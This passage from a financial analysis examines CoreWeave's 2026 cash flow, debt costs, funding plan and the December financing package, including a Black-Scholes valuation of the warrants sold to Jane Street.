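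Lenders have recourse to the parent company for $41.6 billion of the $46.9 billion total, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*. The average cost of the debt was 7.9 percent, down from 9.1 percent in the spring, even though CoreWeave's bonds had recently yielded twice that. High bond yields raise the cost of only new borrowing, and the convertible notes carry low interest.

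Operations brought in $1,975 million of cash, and CoreWeave paid $9,441 million for equipment. The shortfall was about $7.5 billion, up from $5.7 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first. Global Data Center Hub points out that deferred revenue, mostly customers' advance payments, rose by $2,127 million, more than the entire operating cash flow. But unpaid customer bills grew by $1,741 million. Without these two effects, operations would have produced about $1.6 billion, or 43 percent of revenue, slightly below the 47 percent of the first two quarters.

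### The May forecasts

CoreWeave beat the profit and revenue forecasts it had given with its first-quarter results. It also spent more than it had planned.

| | Forecast in May | Result or forecast in November |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2026 | $12–13 billion | $13.0–13.3 billion |
| Adjusted operating income, 2026 | $0.9–1.1 billion | $1.275–1.375 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | Low double digits by the fourth quarter | 10.4% in the third quarter |
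| Annualized revenue at year-end | $18–19 billion | $20–21 billion |
| Capital expenditure, 2026 | $31–35 billion | $37–39 billion |

The annualized figure comes from 钛媒体's *CoreWeave称已落实2027年底前积压订单所需融资* (2026). In May, Brent Thill of Jefferies had asked why management was so confident of earning $919 million in adjusted operating income in the second half. CoreWeave now expected about $1.2 billion.

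Chief financial officer Nitin Agrawal had blamed the thin margin on new capacity not yet earning revenue. The third-quarter results support his explanation, because the margin doubled right after CoreWeave added more than 300 megawatts in June. Total operating expenses fell to 94 cents per dollar of revenue, from $1.07 in the first quarter. If overheads stayed at about 9 cents, the two largest costs were about 85 cents, still above the 75 or 80 cents his explanation implies.

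Higher prices also helped. After the 25 percent increase in July, CoreWeave raised prices by another 10 percent later in the quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub. Its older chips cost customers 30 to 50 percent more than in the second quarter. Revenue was $136 million above the midpoint of the August forecast, and adjusted operating income was $149 million above its midpoint. Extra revenue with almost no extra cost could come from higher prices or from installed chips that went into service early. CoreWeave did not raise its year-end forecast for active power, which suggests prices played a large part. Some of the improvement may disappear when chips become easier to get.

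CoreWeave forecast $1.05–1.15 billion of interest for the fourth quarter, well above the $747–847 million of adjusted operating income that its full-year forecast implied. The margin it needed to cover its expected interest rose from about 15 percent in May to nearly 23 percent by November.

Global Data Center Hub correctly concludes that the business does not yet earn enough to cover what it has borrowed, but the gap is narrowing. Interest exceeded adjusted operating income by $515 million in the first quarter, $512 million in the second and $467 million in the third. The midpoints of the forecasts imply a gap of about $300 million in the fourth. CoreWeave aims for an adjusted profit in the first half of 2028, presumably after interest, since its adjusted operating income is already positive.

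An analyst quoted in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". The third-quarter results do not settle whether that is right. Revenue grew by 42 percent in three months and debt by 34 percent, which is better than in the second quarter, but CoreWeave had not yet incurred a full quarter's interest on much of the new debt.

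### The November funding plan

Chief executive Michael Intrator told analysts that CoreWeave would not use the unsecured debt market at current yields and did not need to. Agrawal said the same held through 2027. Some of the company's bonds were yielding over 16 percent, so it could hardly have afforded to borrow there anyway. Because the commitment covers only current yields, CoreWeave can return to the market if yields fall.

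But unsecured debt had been CoreWeave's main source of new money. Between January and September, the company added $25.9 billion to its debt after repayments. Bonds and convertible notes made up $14.5 billion of that, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The plan replaces them with chip-backed loans, customers' advance payments, supplier credit and cash from operations. Intrator expected most of the capital for 2027 to come from customers and hardware partners such as Nvidia, Wheatley (2026) reported in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*.

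The most immediate part was about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits, which CoreWeave expected within three months. The company said customers had prepaid on 70 percent of its deals in 2026, in some cases for the whole contract. More than $3 billion of the $9 billion was for equipment already in service, so CoreWeave could spend it on something else.

At 7.9 percent, borrowing $9 billion would cost about $710 million a year. Prepayments are much cheaper, unless CoreWeave gives customers a lower price in return. It has not disclosed any such discount. But the more of its backlog CoreWeave collects now, the less cash the same contracts will produce around 2030, shortly before its bonds and convertible notes fall due.

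CoreWeave says chip-backed loans can cover 70 to 100 percent of a deal's equipment costs. Cape Fear Advisors read the seven existing loan agreements and found a range of 60 to 90 percent, with 70 percent on the newest. The parent company must fund the rest, and it also pays the interest on its own notes and most of the supplier credit, which had reached $6.9 billion. Switching from bonds to supplier credit therefore satisfies the November promise without reducing what the parent owes.

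Agrawal projected less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt through 2027, according to Dina. He also planned an investment-grade loan. Early talks suggested it would yield 7 to 7.5 percent, less than half the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds.

### The share price in November and December

CoreWeave reported these results in a bad month for AI shares. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters cited worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

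CoreWeave's shares had fallen more than 40 percent in a month when it published its results, and they rose more than 5 percent in late trading that day. The company was then worth $22.4 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026), or about a sixth of its backlog. Shareholders can expect only what remains of the backlog after the company has paid its running costs, equipment bills and lenders.

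On Friday, December 4, CoreWeave's shares fell about 12 percent to $47.94. The company announced its new financing the next Monday, and the shares fell another 5.65 percent, after dropping about 10 percent before the market opened. That left them about 75 percent below their June 2025 peak, according to 金融界's *前一笔投资已亏56%，华尔街量化巨头为何再砸30亿美元押注CoreWeave？* (2026).

### Who owes what in the $9.5 billion

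CoreWeave combined a loan, a customer advance and two share sales into one total. Only the loan adds to its debt, but all four have a cost.

| Source | Amount ($ million) | Who provides it | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 4.5 | Up to 4,347 | Lenders | Principal and interest from a CoreWeave subsidiary, which relies on Meta's payments |
| Units of shares and warrants | 3,000 | Jane Street | Shares, and the right to buy more at $95 |
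| Sales at market prices | About 650 | Investors in the market | Shares |
| Prepayment | More than 1,500 | An unnamed new customer | Computing service, or possibly a refund |

When CoreWeave announced the $9.5 billion package on December 7, it had completed only the $650 million of share sales, less than a tenth of the total. The company was still "in the process of entering into" the loan, according to its prospectus, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. Jane Street's purchase was due to close on December 9, and CoreWeave was still expecting the customer's prepayment.

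The borrower on DDTL 4.5 is a subsidiary called CoreWeave Financing DDTL IV-V. The collateral is the chips, Meta's contract and the agreement for a site in Dalton, Georgia. CoreWeave describes the debt as non-recourse, so the lenders would generally have no claim on the parent company if Meta's payments fell short. It describes DDTL 4.0, the March 2026 loan, the same way.

The lenders provide the whole amount at closing, but part of it goes into escrow, an account from which CoreWeave can draw only under agreed conditions. This gives CoreWeave more certainty than a lender's promise to provide the money later. But CoreWeave probably pays interest on some of the money before it can use it, which it would not do with an ordinary delayed draw loan.

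Investors ordered more than $8 billion of the six-year loan, nearly twice the amount on offer, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). Despite that demand, lenders got better terms than in March. The interest rate is 3 percentage points above SOFR, compared with 2.25 on DDTL 4.0, and lenders reportedly pay only $98.75 for every $100 the subsidiary owes. On the full loan, the higher margin initially adds about $33 million a year in interest, and the discount adds a one-time cost of about $54 million.

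Fitch expected to rate the loan A-minus, equivalent to the A3 that Moody's gave DDTL 4.0. Meta was the customer for both loans, so neither the rating nor the customer explains the higher price. Lenders had most likely become more wary of CoreWeave, or of AI loans in general. But a contract with Meta still made a large difference. In August, CoreWeave had agreed to pay 5.5 percentage points above SOFR on DDTL 5.5, which had a junk rating.

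CoreWeave raised the $650 million by selling about 13.1 million shares at roughly $50 each under its September program. The same shares would have raised almost $1.1 billion at the September price of about $83.

The new customer's prepayment comes with a new contract, which probably needs chips of its own.

Jane Street agreed to buy 50 million units at $60 each. Each unit contains either one ordinary share or one pre-funded warrant, plus one warrant to buy a share for $95 until December 19, 2031. The holder of a pre-funded warrant has paid almost the full price of a share and can collect it later for a token amount. The units include 7 million ordinary shares and 43 million pre-funded warrants. Jane Street, which had already reported holding 27.6 million shares, may not use the warrants to own more than 9.9 percent of the company.

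Jane Street had made an earlier $1 billion investment in April at $109 a share, which had since lost 56 percent of its value. The trading firm also has a $6 billion contract for CoreWeave's service, and said the new purchase reflected its confidence that CoreWeave could support its growing need for AI infrastructure. A customer that relies on CoreWeave has a reason to keep it in business, so the purchase is weaker evidence of the shares' value than a purchase by an investor without a contract.

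### What the $95 warrant is worth

CoreWeave said Jane Street was paying a 25 percent premium, because $60 is 25 percent more than Friday's closing price of $47.94. That calculation counts the whole $60 as the price of a share, but the $60 also buys Jane Street a five-year warrant.

The warrant has value even though nobody would pay $95 for a $48 share today. If CoreWeave's shares reach $150 before it expires, the holder can buy one for $95 and make $55. If they stay below $95, the holder lets the warrant expire and loses nothing more. A warrant is therefore worth more when the share price is more volatile.

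The Black-Scholes formula, the standard model for pricing options, puts a number on it:

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

C is the value of the warrant, S the share price ($47.94), K the price at which the holder can buy ($95), T the time left (about 5.03 years) and r the interest rate (4 percent). N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. σ is the volatility, which measures how widely the share price swings, as a yearly percentage.

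At 60 percent volatility, d₁ is 0.31 and d₂ is −1.03, so N(d₁) is 0.623 and N(d₂) is 0.151. The first term is $47.94 × 0.623, or $29.88. The second is $95 × 0.818 × 0.151, or $11.74. The factor 0.818 converts a payment in five years into today's money. The warrant is worth the difference, $18.14, so Jane Street in effect pays $41.86 for the share.

| Volatility | Value of one warrant | Price left for the share | Compared with $47.94 | Value of all 50 million warrants |
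|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $9.68 | $50.32 | 5% premium | $0.5 billion |
| 60% | $18.14 | $41.86 | 13% discount | $0.9 billion |
| 80% | $25.78 | $34.22 | 29% discount | $1.3 billion |
| 100% | $32.15 | $27.85 | 42% discount | $1.6 billion |

The figures for 60 percent and above match those of Cape Fear Advisors, which puts the break-even point at about 46 percent. Above that point, Jane Street pays less than the market price for its shares.

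A volatility of 46 percent corresponds to typical daily moves of about 3 percent. CoreWeave's shares had just fallen by 12 and then nearly 6 percent on consecutive trading days, and by 15.5 percent on one day in October. They will probably be less volatile on average over five years than in those weeks, so a volatility of 100 percent is likely too high. But even 60 percent, or daily moves of just under 4 percent, gives a discount of 13 percent.

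The formula is only approximate here because it assumes that the holder can trade freely and that volatility stays constant. It also ignores the new shares CoreWeave would issue if Jane Street exercised the warrants, but correcting for that lowers the value by only about 60 cents at 60 percent volatility. A buyer that could not easily sell or hedge the warrants would pay less than the formula's value, but Jane Street trades options professionally and can offset some of the risk by selling other CoreWeave shares.

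The deal can still be good for CoreWeave despite the discount. Raising $3 billion at $47.94 a share would have meant issuing 62.6 million shares instead of 50 million, and an offering that large would probably have pushed the price down. Existing shareholders are better off with the units if the price stays below $95. If it rises well above that, they give up part of the gain, though CoreWeave would receive $4.75 billion when Jane Street bought the other 50 million shares.

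The warrants partly undo the protection against dilution that CoreWeave bought in September, when it spent $566 million on capped calls to offset new shares from its convertible notes at share prices between $97.85 and $199.70. The warrants it sold in December cover 50 million new shares and apply at any share price from $95 up.

The 50 million shares equal about 9 percent of CoreWeave's third-quarter average of roughly 560 million, and the $95 warrants could add another 50 million. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said the potential dilution was greater than the market had expected. Nick Del Deo of MoffettNathanson considered the sale very large for a company worth about $25.7 billion.

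Monday's fall reduced that value by about $1.5 billion. The discount to Jane Street is worth only $0.3 billion to $1.0 billion at volatilities between 60 and 100 percent, so it probably was not the only cause of the fall. On the same day, Bloomberg's research arm cut its forecast of neoclouds' total capital expenditure from 2027 to 2030 by 41 percent, to $755 billion, according to 金融界.

### Whether the backlog is funded through 2027

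CoreWeave said that the new financing met its parent-level capital needs for the existing backlog through the end of 2027. That excludes the loans its subsidiaries still need for buying chips, and any money for new contracts, so some headlines were wrong to describe its contracts as fully funded.

A rough estimate suggests that the narrower claim is plausible. In August, Agrawal expected that by December about a third of the backlog would come from contracts on which delivery had not begun. A third of $132.5 billion is about $44 billion. If equipment costs 60 percent of a contract's value, as in the invented example, CoreWeave still has to buy about $26 billion of equipment for those contracts. If loans cover 70 percent of that cost, the parent's share is about $8 billion.

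The parent also has its own debts to repay. CoreWeave owes $10.974 billion of principal in 2027, up from the $6.184 billion it had expected as of June. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43 to 62 percent of this, or $4.7–6.8 billion, is outside the chip-backed loans. Adding the $8 billion for equipment would bring the parent's total need to about $13–15 billion.

To meet this need, CoreWeave has about $3.65 billion from the share sales and expects more than $10.5 billion in prepayments and deposits, including the new customer's, for a total of about $14 billion. It can also use the cash left from its active contracts after their loans are paid, although much of that will go to interest on the parent's notes. Together, these sources are just about enough to cover the estimated need. That estimate is low, however, because it leaves out fourth-quarter purchases and any chips still missing from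 contracts that have begun.

Most of the $14 billion comes from customers who have not yet paid. If the new customer's contract was not part of the existing backlog, its $1.5 billion should not count in full, because CoreWeave will need at least some of it to serve that customer.

The subsidiaries' loans leave a larger gap. On the same assumptions, they would have to supply about $18 billion for the contracts that have not begun. DDTL 4.5 provides $4.3 billion, and at the end of September CoreWeave could still draw about $5 billion from its three other recent loans, which leaves roughly $9 billion to arrange. Lenders' orders for DDTL 4.5 suggest that CoreWeave can borrow against Meta's contracts even in a bad market. Loans backed by OpenAI's contracts would be harder to sell and cost more, and a large part of the backlog depends on OpenAI.

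The claim also assumes that the data centers open on time. A delay postpones the customer's payments, but not always the loan repayments. Under DDTL 2.1, repayments stay the same even if CoreWeave agrees to a lower price or a shorter contract with the customer, unless the lenders agree to change them. In either case the parent may have to cover the shortfall, and the plan leaves little money for that.

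CoreWeave said that any more money it raised at the parent company in 2027 would be for growth. At the end of September it had more than 4.6 gigawatts of contracted power but only 1.7 gigawatts running, so it will owe rent on a lot of space whether or not it finds customers. It will need more money from shareholders to serve new customers. At Monday's closing price of about $45, it would have to issue 22 million shares to raise $1 billion, the same amount Jane Street paid for 9 million shares in April.
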